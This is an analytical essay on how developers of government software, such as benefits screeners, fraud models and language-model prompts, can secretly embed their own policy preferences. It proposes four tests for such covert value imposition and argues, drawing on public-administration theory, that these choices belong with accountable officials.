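# Covert value imposition by developers of public-sector algorithms, and how to detect it

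## How policy choices get into government software

Public agencies use software to screen applicants for benefits, calculate taxes, issue fines and select cases for inspection. Someone has to turn the law behind each task into instructions that a computer can run, and the law rarely settles every choice this involves. Covert value imposition occurs when a developer knowingly builds their own policy preference into such a system, without authority, and hides it from the accountable official. A developer here is anyone who designs, codes, trains, configures or prompts the system, whether a civil servant, a contractor's employee or the contractor itself. The accountable official is the minister, agency head or delegate who has legal authority over the policy.

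In an invented example, a state agency hires a contractor to build an online tool that tells households whether they probably qualify for food assistance. One rule in the agency's specification bars anyone who left a job voluntarily in the past sixty days, unless they upload written proof of a good reason. The contractor's engineer thinks the rule is cruel, because people who walk out on an abusive employer seldom have such proof. She writes the code so that ticking a box marked "I had a good reason" is enough. The agency copies the tool's answer on this point into the application file and caseworkers do not ask again, so some families receive help that the written rule denies them. The project keeps a log in which developers record departures from the specification, but she does not record this one or tell anyone about it.

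"Do I Qualify?", a screening tool described in *Metamorphic Debugging for Accountable Software* (2024), predicts whether a household is eligible for five benefits under Pennsylvania's handbooks, including food assistance and subsidised child care, before the household files a full application. A mistake in such a tool can cause a family to go without benefits it is legally entitled to.

### Discretion, from the front desk to the design office

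Discretion is the choice that a law or instruction leaves to the person applying it. The standard account of discretion at the lower levels of government comes from the American political scientist Michael Lipsky. *Toward a Theory of Street-Level Bureaucracy*, his 1969 conference paper, drew together material on police officers, teachers and lower-court judges, who dealt constantly with citizens, worked with considerable independence and could greatly affect those citizens' lives. In the book *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), Lipsky argued that such workers make policy as well as carry it out, because their separate decisions add up to what the agency does. He wrote that policy takes shape in "the crowded offices and daily encounters of street-level workers". He expected little change, because many of the tasks were too complicated for fixed instructions and he thought society was unwilling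 to let machines make decisions about people.

Several of his examples come close to what the engineer did. Rules at the US Veterans Administration barred its hospitals from treating outpatients, except those who needed tests before a planned admission. Doctors who disliked the restriction seem to have put patients on the pre-admission list with no real plan to admit them. The evidence is indirect but suggestive. After the administration allowed outpatient care, one hospital took 148 patients into the new programme in five months, its pre-admission list fell from 122 to 73, and 51 patients moved directly from the list to the programme. In 1968 the Boston housing authority adopted a rule meant to integrate its projects racially by limiting which vacancies staff could offer. Staff who wanted to keep favouring elderly, poor white applicants told them how to qualify as emergencies, and found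 their files while other people's stayed lost. Any definition of the practice has to cover both cases, because both groups used exceptions and paperwork to replace the rule with their own judgment, the doctors to help poor veterans and the housing staff to keep projects segregated.

Those workers handled cases one at a time. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) described agencies where hardly anyone still did. It called them system-level bureaucracies, because discretion had moved from caseworkers to the people who design the software. Its evidence was the history of two Dutch operations, student grants and speeding fines. Officials who awarded student grants had once judged need more or less as they saw fit, and might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, and automating one step of the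 work forced the agency to standardise the steps before it. By the early 1980s officials did little more than press a button to accept the computer's proposal, and after a new statute in 1986 most staff just keyed in forms. Speeding fines changed more abruptly. Until 1990 a police officer, a prosecutor and a judge could each consider the circumstances. After that, cameras recorded the offence and a central agency's system sent out a fixed fine.

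This took the individual clerk's prejudices out of routine decisions, which Bovens and Zouridis recognized as an attraction. But somebody still had to choose definitions, specify what vague terms meant and decide which databases to link, and each choice now applied to every case. Bovens and Zouridis asked who checks the designers and to whom the designers answer. Their two histories are good evidence that caseworkers lost discretion, but give less evidence of how designers used their own. In the clearest example, the student finance system applied a particular interpretation of the travel-expense rules that an administrative court rejected. Nothing in the account suggests that anyone had hidden this interpretation. Bovens and Zouridis also confined their claim to large "decision-making factories" that process thousands of cases under a legal framework, and left open whether it applies to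 teaching, nursing and policing.

The same two scholars returned to the subject with Marlies van Eck, who had studied Dutch child benefit and income tax in 2015 and 2016. In *Automated Discretion*, Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) report that software alone made 77% of child benefit decisions in 2014 and settled about 90% of the 11 million tax returns that citizens file each year. In both systems the content of the decision rules was "virtually untraceable". The programs had grown by additions over many years, and even IT experts could not separate the rules from the rest of the process. At the agency that collects traffic fines, a small group of developers worked in their own building and proposed changes, which managers then considered. Ministers and senior managers kept their formal authority, since every new application still needed a decision by one of them. It is less clear how much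 control such a decision gives them when they cannot read the rules. Zouridis and colleagues called for more empirical research on this relationship between developers and managers.

Other researchers doubt that discretion moved so completely. In a 2007 study that Zouridis and colleagues discuss, Jorna and Wagenaar found that Dutch operational staff kept room for interpretation and that the technology mainly concealed it. In a largely conceptual paper, *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*, Goldsmith and Yang (2025) argue that AI redistributes discretion across the levels of an institution rather than simply shrinking or enlarging it. Both points are compatible with the engineer's case, which requires only that whoever writes a rule into the system has some discretion over it.

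### From statute to running code

Several groups of people handle a rule before it reaches an applicant, and few of those people see the whole process. Legislators pass a statute that anyone can read. The agency's legal and policy staff then turn it into a specification, a plain-language list of what the software must do. The accountable official, or someone acting for them, normally approves the policy at this stage. The rule then goes to other people, whose work the official is much less likely to read.

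In the United States those people often work for a contractor. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a paper on access to food assistance, notes that benefits software has to connect with proprietary mainframes and that few firms can work with such old government systems. Vendors therefore face little pressure to compete on performance. The shortage of vendors may also make it hard for an agency to insist on a close look at the code, or to switch vendors if the current one refuses.

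The contractor's engineers then replace the specification's sentences with exact conditions. They must settle obvious details, such as an income limit, and less obvious ones, such as the score at which a model flags a case or the wording of a prompt. Reading the program afterwards does not fully explain these choices because, as *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles* (2025) points out, a statement of how a program operates does not reveal why the coder read the legal text in one way and not another. Intellectual property rights can also keep outsiders from seeing the code, even when an administration wrote it in-house. The paper's example is the legal dispute over BOSCO, a Spanish program connected with an energy subsidy.

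Someone who knows the law should check the finished software during testing. An experiment by Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024), in *Code-ifying the Law*, gives some idea of how this can fail. They asked fifteen teams to turn an excerpt from the US Bankruptcy Code into an online advice tool. Nine teams had only computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with an advanced law student. Thirteen of the fifteen tools, including five of the six from mixed teams, had a structural fault that made their advice wrong or incomplete, and the participants did not recognise the errors. In half of the mixed teams the law student took no part in testing, and one law student told a partner who was debugging, "it doesn't seem like you need my help for that."

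These were students working for a few hours, in conditions Escher and colleagues compare to a nonprofit project or a legal hackathon, so their error rate is weak evidence of how a well-funded contractor would perform. The lawyers left the code to the programmers and took their word that it worked, a division of labour that is easier to imagine elsewhere. Escher and colleagues also cite earlier research which found that government contractors often leave testing out of their proposals to bid lower. The same research found that a benefits system in Colorado asked food assistance applicants whether they were "beggars", a term that appears in no statute or supplementary guidance.

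Once the software is deployed, officials are responsible for its decisions even if they don't know how it makes them. According to *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles*, the administrative unit that signs a decision gives the software legal cover, whether or not anyone in the unit has examined the program. Applicants see only the questions on the screen and the result. For most of them, as *Envisioning a Human-AI collaborative system to transform policies into decision models* (2022) puts it, the automated version is the "effective" policy, since it is the one they encounter in everyday life. In the invented case, the agency head has approved a rule that requires written proof, but the software only requires applicants to tick a box.

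### Four tests

A developer covertly imposes values when four conditions all hold. First, the developer makes a choice that affects policy by changing who gets what across a class of cases. Second, the developer knows the choice has this effect and wants that result as policy. Third, neither the law nor the accountable official gave the developer authority to make the choice. Fourth, the developer conceals the choice from that official.

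Developers choose many small settings and report hardly any of them, usually because nobody has asked. A developer conceals a choice only if she has good reason to think the official would want to know about it, and she keeps quiet or describes it misleadingly so that the official will not find out. The engineer knew what the log was for, so her blank entry meets that standard. Her generous preference does not affect the tests, and she would also have met all four if she had secretly made the proof requirement stricter.

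Small changes to her story take it outside the definition.

| Variant of the case | Affects policy? | Knows it and wants it as policy? | Lacks authority? | Conceals it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She softens the rule and tells nobody | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Error: she misreads the specification and thinks a tick is enough | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Statistical bias: a model that judges applicants' reasons marks down rural ones, and nobody has noticed | Yes | No | Yes | No |
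| Fraud for gain: she makes the tool pass her cousin's application | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Order from above: the agency head tells her to drop the proof requirement, and she gladly does | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Open limit: she tells the agency in writing that she will not code the requirement | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Error is the hardest thing to distinguish from covert value imposition, because both can produce identical code. *Catala* (2021), which presents a programming language for legal texts, compares two encodings of French family benefits. One of them, from the open-source project OpenFisca, had missed that the income cap does not apply to single-child families in overseas territories. The project corrected the omission after hearing about it, and there is no sign that anyone had wanted the cap to apply there. A consistent lean in one direction does not prove intent either. The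 teams that Escher and colleagues observed tended to make the law harsher than it is without realising it. Escher and colleagues note that some legal scholars suspect programmers of deliberately distorting the law to suit their own ideology, but the experiment did not test for that.

Statistical bias can later become covert value imposition. Suppose the contractor fits a model to past decisions, and the model reproduces earlier caseworkers' suspicion of rural applicants. This is not value imposition while it goes unnoticed. If the engineer then notices the pattern, approves of it and hides it from the agency, she meets all four tests from that day on. If she leaves it alone only because the deadline is tomorrow, she is negligent, perhaps badly, but she is not pursuing a policy of her own.

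The cousin's case is simple fraud, since the rule stays the same for everyone else. A harder case is a contractor that earns a fee for each approved application and quietly loosens the proof requirement to collect more fees. This changes the rule for everyone, and an auditor reading the code could not tell it from the engineer's act. The two differ in motive, because the contractor wants money and has no particular view about who deserves food assistance. When someone has both motives, fraud and covert value imposition are hard to separate.

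When an engineer is ordered to make a change, whose preference she is carrying out depends on who gave the order. If the agency head asks for the change and wants it kept off the log, the engineer is carrying out the accountable official's preference. The agency head may be breaking the law and deceiving the legislature, and the engineer may be wrong to go along, but a developer has not taken over the official's role. If the order comes from the contractor's project manager and the agency is not told, the manager or the company is imposing the preference and the engineer is helping, because the manager has no more authority over eligibility than she does.

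When the engineer refuses openly, the agency can overrule her, find another engineer or reconsider the rule, and in each case the accountable official knows what is going on.

People can agree that the engineer's original act meets all four tests and still disagree about whether she did wrong. One view is that accountable officials should set the values in public software, so a developer who secretly substitutes their own acts illegitimately, however bad the rule. Others hold that secret resistance to a sufficiently unjust rule can be legitimate. Some have argued this about what Rosemary O'Leary calls guerrilla government, in which public servants work against their superiors' wishes, often covertly. A third view mainly blames the agency's process, which let a policy choice reach an engineer without making anyone responsible for noticing it.

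## Where a developer can place a preference

The engineer in the food assistance example changed how a program applied one written rule. Developers of government systems must also choose many other settings that change who gets what. The software will not run without most of these settings, so they look like engineering to a manager, and often to the developer too. Research on them mostly concerns choices that people made openly or without much thought, but it is still useful here because a setting affects applicants the same way whatever the developer's motive.

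### Ambiguous rules

Even a rule as seemingly simple as a speed limit leaves choices to the programmer. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and two colleagues gave 52 programmers the speed readings from an hour-long car journey and asked each of them to write a program that issued tickets. According to Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?*, a blog post about the experiment, the programs issued anything from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit. The programmers had to decide whether ten speeding readings in a row made ten offences or one, a question that police officers with speed guns had never faced. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) mentions that they also had to decide whether to enforce the letter of the law or tolerate minor infractions. All but one said afterwards that they would not want to drive on roads policed by their own programs, and the exception wanted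 a backdoor exemption for herself.

*When logic lays down the law* (2018) found the same problem in real regulations on tachographs, the devices that record how long lorry drivers drive and rest. The rules were so often unclear that programmers were deciding what was legally correct.

Developers may also narrow a vague rule because a computer needs a definite one. The bankruptcy statute that Escher and colleagues gave their fifteen teams cancels student loans only if repaying them would cause "undue hardship". Six of the nine teams without a law student copied the phrase onto the screen and left users to interpret it. Two borrowed a definition from disability law, and one dropped the exception. Five of the six teams with law students wrote rules stricter than the courts' tests. Many of the law students replaced a "minimal standard of living" with the federal poverty line, although courts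 have cancelled the loans of people living above it. One law student explained that with the vaguer wording "we won't be able to code it". Because code does need a definite rule, the stricter policy looks like a technical necessity.

Two developers can also write very different code without disagreeing about the law. In *Encoding legislation*, Witt and colleagues had three people separately encode the same provisions of Australia's Copyright Act. In the first week, the coders shared an average of 4.27% of their defined terms and no rules. After the research team tidied the naming and formatting, the figures rose to 39.62% of terms and 16.85% of rules. Some of the remaining gap came from how finely each coder had divided the text. The percentages mean little with only three participants, but a reviewer cannot infer a difference in policy from a difference in code.

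### Missing data

Applicants leave boxes blank, and records from other agencies arrive late or not at all, so the program needs a rule for missing data. If an applicant for food assistance leaves out last month's income, the program could treat the income as zero, which would probably qualify the household. It could also reuse the last known figure, reject the application as incomplete, or send it to a caseworker. Programmers tend to think of this choice as error handling, and a specification that describes only complete applications leaves it to them.

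The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has a default of this kind in its audits by post. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) explains that if a taxpayer does not reply by the deadline, the IRS generally disallows the item it asked about. The paper adds that poorer households may find it harder to understand the notice or obtain the documents, so the default probably costs them money more often. Taxpayers can find out about this rule, but a default in a benefits program may be a single line of code that nobody outside the development team has read.

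### Training labels and input features

A predictive model learns from past cases. The developer gives each case a label, which is the outcome the model should learn to predict. Agencies want to find things like "fraud" or "need", but the label has to be something their records measure, and there are usually several candidates.

Elzayn and colleagues show how much the choice of label can affect who is audited. They simulated two ways of selecting audits among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers. Both used the same type of model and the same overall audit rate of 1.45%, but different labels. A model that predicted how much people had overclaimed in refundable credits would audit 2.84% of Black claimants and 1.09% of other claimants. A model that predicted all underreported tax would audit 0.45% of Black claimants and 1.71% of the others.

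Neither model used race. The difference arises because the claimants who underreport most tend to leave business income off their returns and are disproportionately not Black. The credits label captures only part of what they owe. Returns from Black claimants appear more likely to break the rules on which children a taxpayer may claim, and those violations show up as overclaimed credits. The audit rates by race are estimates, since the IRS does not record race.

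The actual audit rates, about 3.00% for Black claimants and 1.04% for others, resemble the results of the credits label. Elzayn and colleagues attribute much of the disparity to the agency's decision to prioritise overclaimed credits. Public documents describe that decision, so nothing here suggests that a developer acted covertly. Targeting all underreported tax would uncover more of it, but each audit would cost more. An official could reasonably want to make that choice, but a developer may make it in the code by naming one column of a table as the target.

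A developer can also place a preference in the form of the label. In *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022) compared models that predict whether a taxpayer has understated their tax by more than $200 with models that predict the amount. Predicting the amount moved audits substantially towards people with high incomes and brought in more revenue. A developer would describe this change as switching from classification to regression, and most managers would learn nothing from that description about who gets audited. Upgrading a model can also change who gets audited. When Black and colleagues used more flexible classification models, accuracy improved and audits shifted from high earners to middle earners.

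Developers often choose a label because the data is available. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied a health-care system that used patients' costs as a proxy for illness. Because less money was spent on Black patients' care, the system underestimated their needs. Correcting this would have raised Black patients' share of those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

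The developer also chooses the input features, the facts about each person that the model may use. Leaving out a sensitive fact such as sex does not remove its influence if the model uses a closely related one, such as caring responsibilities. Features can also be more informative for some groups than for others. Elzayn and colleagues found suggestive evidence that this adds to the audit disparity, perhaps because the available proxies for child custody are less informative for some taxpayers.

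Developers routinely drop features that add little accuracy, but people may have other reasons to want those features in the system. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), researchers designed models of reoffending risk so that progress in rehabilitation lowers a prisoner's score. If a developer left out the record of that progress, prisoners would lose a way to improve their scores, even if the model's accuracy barely changed.

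### The decision threshold

Many systems produce a score and act on a case when the score exceeds a decision threshold. Suppose a model gives each benefit claim a probability *p* of being fraudulent, and the model is calibrated, which means that about 20% of the claims it scores at 0.2 are fraudulent, and likewise for other scores. The agency can flag a claim or leave it alone. Let C_FP be the harm of accusing an honest person (a false positive) and C_FN the harm of missing a fraud (a false negative), and assume that correct decisions do no harm.

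If the agency flags the claim, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_FP. If it leaves the claim alone, it makes a mistake with probability *p*, so the expected cost is *p* × C_FN. Flagging is therefore the cheaper option when

(1 − *p*) × C_FP < *p* × C_FN

and rearranging this gives

*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN) = *t*.

The result is standard. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a more general version in which correct decisions can also have costs. *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008), an encyclopedia entry, gives the simpler formula, and the popular software library scikit-learn applies the same idea in its manual page *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*. The costs need not be financial; Elkan mentions wasted time and the severity of an illness.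 Only the ratio of the costs affects the threshold, so someone has to decide how many missed frauds are as bad as one false accusation.

Suppose the model scores 10,000 claims: 9,000 at 0.02, 800 at 0.2, 160 at 0.6 and 40 at 0.95. If it is calibrated, about 474 of them are fraudulent. The table gives the expected results for three thresholds.

| Threshold | Judgment it implies | People flagged | Honest people flagged | Frauds missed |
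|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | A false accusation is nine times as bad as a missed fraud | 40 | 2 | 436 |
| 0.5 | The two are equally bad | 200 | 66 | 340 |
| 0.1 | A missed fraud is nine times as bad as a false accusation | 1,000 | 706 | 180 |

Every row uses the same model and data, and only the threshold sets the policy. At 0.1, most of the people flagged are honest, but the threshold is still right for someone who thinks missing a fraud is nine times as bad as flagging an honest person. Elkan points out that it can be rational to act on a possibility that is probably false, as when a bank refuses a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

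Overall accuracy and the size of an edit are both poor guides to what the edit changes. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the model's accuracy only from 95.9% to 95.6%, a difference few managers would ask about, but it reduces the number of honest people flagged from 66 to 2. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 changes nothing in this example, because no claims have scores in between, while lowering it from 0.25 to 0.15 flags another 800 people.

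Often nobody chooses the threshold. Standard learning methods aim for accuracy and, as Elkan notes, implicitly use a threshold of 0.5. A developer who leaves that default in place has treated the two errors as equally bad, perhaps without realising it. In other agencies the threshold depends on the budget, because staff work down from the highest score until they run out of time. When a model's scores are not calibrated, the formula does not apply directly. Ling and Sheng describe an alternative in which the developer tries different thresholds on past cases and keeps the one whose errors are least bad in total, but somebody must still specify how bad each kind of error is.

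The composition of the training data can have the same effect as changing the threshold. Elkan proved that, in theory, keeping only one in nine of the honest claims in the training data makes a threshold of 0.5 act like one of 0.1. Developers often rebalance data in this way because frauds are rare and models tend to miss them. An official who approves a threshold therefore needs to know about the sampling too. Elkan recommended leaving the data alone and weighing the two kinds of error explicitly at the end, because rebalancing has little effect on some common methods. His approach also lets an official see the policy.

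A threshold determines whom the agency treats differently, and a separate choice determines how. *The Neutrality Fallacy* (2024) contrasts two countries that predict job seekers' prospects. Austria's employment service withheld resources from people with a high risk of long-term unemployment and called its system objective and neutral. Sweden gives additional support to the people with the lowest predicted prospects. *Performativity and Prospective Fairness* (2023) compared an Austrian-style policy with a Flemish-style one in a simplified mathematical model of an employment service, using invented data, so its figures are not estimates for Austria. Overall long-term unemployment was almost the same, at 49% under the Austrian-style policy and 50% under the Flemish-style one. But under the Austrian-style policy, 58% of women became long-term unemployed, more than before the policy, compared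 with 41% of everyone else. Both policies used the same predictive model, so fairness statistics calculated from its predictions alone would not have revealed any difference between them. *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* (Kern, Bach and colleagues, 2021) used real German employment records and likewise found that different ways of classifying job seekers had very different implications for fairness.

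### Equally accurate models

Model multiplicity occurs when many models are about equally accurate but treat individuals differently. It happens because developers make many choices while building a model, and because training usually involves randomness, so running the same program twice can produce two different models. Researchers call the near-best models the Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which four accounts of a murder conflict. The set contains every model whose error on a given dataset is within a small margin of a baseline model's.

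*Allocation Multiplicity* (Jain, Wang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the effect with ten people competing for five places. Six of the ten are qualified, but the decision-maker does not know which. Two equally good models each select five people, four of them qualified, but the two selections differ. There are 60 possible selections with exactly four qualified people, since there are 15 ways to choose four of the six qualified people and four ways to choose one of the unqualified. If the agency judges a selection only by how many qualified people it contains, it has no reason to prefer any of the 60. A developer who does have a preference could follow it without worsening the performance figures.

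Developers can have good reasons to search these alternatives openly. In credit, employment and housing, US anti-discrimination law may require organisations to look for an equally accurate but less discriminatory model. A developer who secretly ran the same search to get a policy result they preferred would be covertly imposing their values.

Recent work suggests that a developer has less room here than you would expect from the number 60. In a case study of health-care places, Jain and colleagues compared the selections from a sample of near-best models with all the equally good selections. The models missed many of the less discriminatory ones, partly because they had learned from the same data and shared its biases, so all of them rated some qualified people as risky. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* found that similarly accurate models can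 agree about individual prisoners far more than in the theoretical worst case. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) reports that, for medical data, conflicts between models shrink when a larger model improves accuracy.

Still, organisations usually deploy one model without considering the others, as *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* also observes, and an official who sees only one model has nothing to compare it with. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) proposes measuring how far the alternatives disagree about each person. It argues that when they disagree sharply, none of them can reliably predict that person's case, however accurate they are on average. The recidivism study tested a simple remedy that gives each prisoner the lowest risk score any of the models produces. The developer then no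 longer chooses which model to use. This remedy also gives every prisoner the benefit of the doubt, and someone with authority should approve that policy.

### What staff see

In some systems, a member of staff makes the decision after seeing a score or a recommendation. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, for example, the staff who screen child-welfare calls see a risk score. Someone has to decide whether such a score appears as a number or a coloured label, whether the reasons appear beside it, and whether staff must explain in writing when they disagree. In the fraud example, the screen could mark each of the 160 claims that scored 0.6 "high risk" in red, or it could state that about four in ten claims like this are honest. Both are accurate, but caseworkers would probably treat the claims differently. A team that sees the screen's design as a usability matter may never show these alternatives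 to an official.

How strongly displays affect decisions has to be tested. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) notes that there is little evidence on whether differences between equally accurate models affect people's final decisions. Its field experiment in college admissions tests this by randomly assigning each reviewer to see the scores of one of two such models. Because the assignment is random, a systematic difference in decisions between the two groups of reviewers must come from the scores and not from the applicants.

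### Instructions and training for language models

Agencies can use language models to answer the public's questions, summarise files or sort applications. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the software gives the model before each user's request, and the model's reply depends on both. Suppose the food assistance agency uses a model to read applicants' letters about why they left a job and mark each reason as good or not. One system prompt might tell the model to accept any plausible account, and another to accept only accounts that include names and dates. Either could pass as a faithful version of a rule about "good reasons", but the second would reject a frightened applicant's short letter if it left out names or dates.

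Developers often revise prompts to correct the format of answers or stop a recurring mistake, so a change of policy can look like another small repair. Prompts are at least written in ordinary language, and government staff with no programming background have written some of them. But a prompt does not fully control a model, which may respond differently to two similar letters, so an official who reads the prompt will not know exactly what policy applicants face.

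Fine-tuning changes the model itself. The developer trains it further on examples, such as letters paired with the right answers. This adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until it tends to answer as the examples do. In another version, people compare pairs of answers, and the training makes the kind they prefer more likely. The policy lies in the examples or in the guidance followed by the people comparing answers. If most of the examples accept short letters, the model will tend to accept them too, although no sentence states that rule. The training can also affect cases that the examples never covered. To a manager, fine-tuning may look like routine work to improve quality.

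Refusal rules determine which requests the model declines. Developers can write them into the system prompt, train them into the model, or enforce them with a separate filter on requests or answers. These rules usually exist for safety, so officials may not think of them as eligibility policy. But suppose a filter blocks any letter that describes violence. Applicants who left a job because their employer hit them would have to wait for a caseworker, while people who left because their car broke down would get an answer immediately. The company that supplied the model may have written the filter for customers around the world, without considering food assistance.

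### Who makes each choice

Responsibility for these choices is often unclear even when everyone acts in good faith. *Catala* reports that programmers in French agencies often write the code without looking at the statute. Interviews at one large administration suggested that the division of labour between lawyers and programmers is artificial. The table below describes a typical arrangement, though practice varies between agencies. Its last column covers only future decisions. To correct past ones, the agency also has to find the people affected and reconsider their cases.

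| Design choice | Who usually makes it | Record it leaves | How easily the agency can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading of an ambiguous rule | Agency lawyers, or programmers where the specification is silent | Specification and code, but often no reason for the reading | Easily, by editing and retesting the code |
| Default for missing data | Programmers | A line of code, sometimes an entry in the specification | Easily |
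| Training label | Data scientists, sometimes on the agency's instructions | Training code and notes on the data | With difficulty: the model needs retraining and perhaps new data |
| Input features | Data scientists | A list of features in the training code | Requires retraining |
| Decision threshold | Data scientists or managers | A number in the code or a settings file | Very easily |
| Choice among equally accurate models | Data scientists, or chance | The deployed model, and the alternatives if the team kept them | Easily if alternatives exist, otherwise requires retraining |
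| Display shown to staff | Interface designers | Screen designs and code | Easily, though staff may keep old habits |
| System prompt | Contractor's or agency's staff | A text, with earlier versions if the team saves them | Very easily |
| Fine-tuning | The model's supplier or a contractor | Training examples and guidance for the people who judge answers | Requires an earlier copy of the model, or retraining |
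| Refusal rules | The model's supplier, sometimes a contractor | Prompt text, filter settings or training examples | Easily in a prompt or filter the agency controls, with difficulty inside the model |

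## The case for leaving values to accountable officials

Many of the people who choose these settings have no legal authority over policy. Those who want accountable officials to set the values in public software can accept this, as long as officials can find out what the developers chose and change it.

### From voters to code

This view starts from a model of government that the American political scientist Emmette Redford called "overhead democracy". As Overeem (2010) explains in *The politics-administration dichotomy*, authority rises from voters to the elected bodies that make law, then passes down through the ranks of the administration. Accountability runs the opposite way, so in the food assistance example the engineer answers to her company, the company to the agency head, the agency head to the legislature, and the legislators to the voters.

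Suppose a voter thinks the sixty-day rule is cruel. He can complain to his legislator, who can question the agency head, who can order a change or ask for a new law. Each step depends on people knowing what the agency does. After the engineer's edit, the agency head would tell the legislator, in good faith but falsely, that the tool requires written proof. Voters would then judge the agency head for a policy the agency does not have.

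On this view, the benefit to some families does not excuse the edit. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) considers "non-instrumental" arguments for accountability, which treat it as valuable apart from any good effects. An agency owes people an account of how it uses its power over them, even if this does not improve its decisions. The paper also distinguishes direct accountability, in which the public can see what an agency does, from indirect accountability through auditors. The engineer undermines both, because the public reads a rule that the software does not apply and an auditor finds no record of the edit in the log.

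Real governments fit the model only loosely. Few people vote on the basis of one eligibility rule, and contractors make the chain longer. Kettl (2009) argues in *Administrative Accountability and the Rule of Law* that government staff often lack the capacity to oversee the contracts they manage. The agency head in the example cannot discipline the engineer directly and may never know who she is. These weaknesses are a good reason to strengthen supervision of contractors, but they also raise some doubt about how much democratic control there was for the engineer to undermine.

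### Finer and Friedrich

The political scientists Carl Friedrich and Herman Finer had the best-known debate about this kind of control. Friedrich (1940), in *Public policy and the nature of administrative responsibility*, argued that parliaments could not effectively control a modern civil service and that government had to rely heavily on officials' own sense of professional responsibility. Finer replied in 1941.

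Finer wanted elected representatives to decide what public servants do "to the most minute degree that is technically feasible" (Turner 2023, *Carl Friedrich's Path to "Totalitarianism"*). He objected that Friedrich's kind of responsibility was only a feeling, which nothing enforced except loyalty to professional standards. The engineer feels this responsibility strongly. She believes she is protecting people whom the agency has let down, and she may be right, but if she is wrong, nobody is in a position to correct her.

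Friedrich based his case on the limits of what outsiders can understand. He wrote that the people have no specific will about the technicalities of a task such as collecting revenue, and only want it done well. Kettl traces a similar argument to a 1936 essay by John Gaus, another American scholar of administration, who thought that neither voters nor legislators could spell out policy in detail. Administrators would therefore always have discretion, and Gaus, like Friedrich, looked to professional norms to guide it. The argument is stronger for software, because an agency head who does not know what a decision threshold is cannot tell anyone where to set it, while a data scientist could see at once that a colleague had set it badly.

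Instructions to developers are never complete. The specification for the screening tool requires "written proof" of a good reason but might leave open whether a text message from a former manager counts, and the engineer cannot finish the upload page without deciding. Finer's side can tell her to ask the agency. Overeem adds that administrators who fill gaps in a policy do not thereby determine the policy. This distinction is useful but hard to apply in practice. Overeem also discusses Paul Appleby, who argued in 1949 that officials call a question "policy" if someone above them settles it and "administration" if they can leave it to someone below. The agency head may consider text messages a detail, even though the decision determines whether an applicant with no other proof gets help.

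A developer also cannot ask about everything, because a large system involves far more choices than any agency head has time to consider. A workable duty would be to ask about the choices the official would probably care about and to record the others where someone can find them. The engineer could not defend her edit as filling a gap, because the specification required written proof and her code did not.

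Friedrich's theory does not help her much either. Turner quotes his later definition of discretion, under which someone exercising it properly follows a superior's instructions or anticipated reactions, along with the technical requirements of the job. The engineer anticipated the agency's reaction and hid the edit to avoid it. Professional standards also depend on colleagues being able to see the work, and she hid it from them too. Turner, a hostile critic, thinks Friedrich wanted to replace democratic accountability with rule by a "responsible elite". Even if that is fair, an expert elite that polices itself would still need to know what its members were doing. Friedrich and Finer disagreed about how closely politicians could direct experts, but neither position gives a developer the right to deceive the people she works for.

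### The ethic of office

The best-known account of how an official should behave on this view comes from the German sociologist Max Weber. In his 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, he said that an official who thinks an order is mistaken should object to it, but that if the superior insists, the official's honour lies in carrying it out as conscientiously as if he agreed.

This can make officials sound like machines. Norton Long, in *Bureaucracy and Constitutionalism*, compared the administrator of conventional theory to Aristotle's slave, who can follow the commands of reason but cannot reason himself. du Gay and Pedersen (2020), in *Discretion and Bureaucracy*, argue that Weber did not hold this theory. On their reading, his ethic of office forbids arbitrary or unlawful conduct but requires officials to use their judgment, because the law is often ambiguous and people at every level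 must decide which values come first. They also draw on later scholars who valued a civil service that can work for any elected party. Such a service would be hard to achieve if developers hid their preferences in the code, because each new government would inherit policies it did not know about and could not be sure the software followed its instructions.

du Gay and Pedersen's most helpful example comes from a hospital. The sociologist Charles Bosk studied how surgeons in an American hospital dealt with trainees' mistakes. They treated errors of technique or judgment as matters of skill and training. They were much harder on trainees who broke the profession's rules of conduct, which included keeping superiors informed ("no surprises") and "full and honest disclosure". du Gay and Pedersen use the study to argue that professional discretion depends on formal duties like these. A senior surgeon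 can let a trainee make difficult decisions because she expects to hear about it when one goes wrong. By the same standard, an engineer who misread the specification would need more training, and one who hid her edit would have lost the agency's trust.

Trainee surgeons learn these rules on the ward, supervised by their superiors. But an engineer at a software company may never have met anyone from the agency, and Kettl points out that the organisations that now deliver public programmes have very different professional cultures. So even if the ethic of office is sound, the people who most need it may not be familiar with it.

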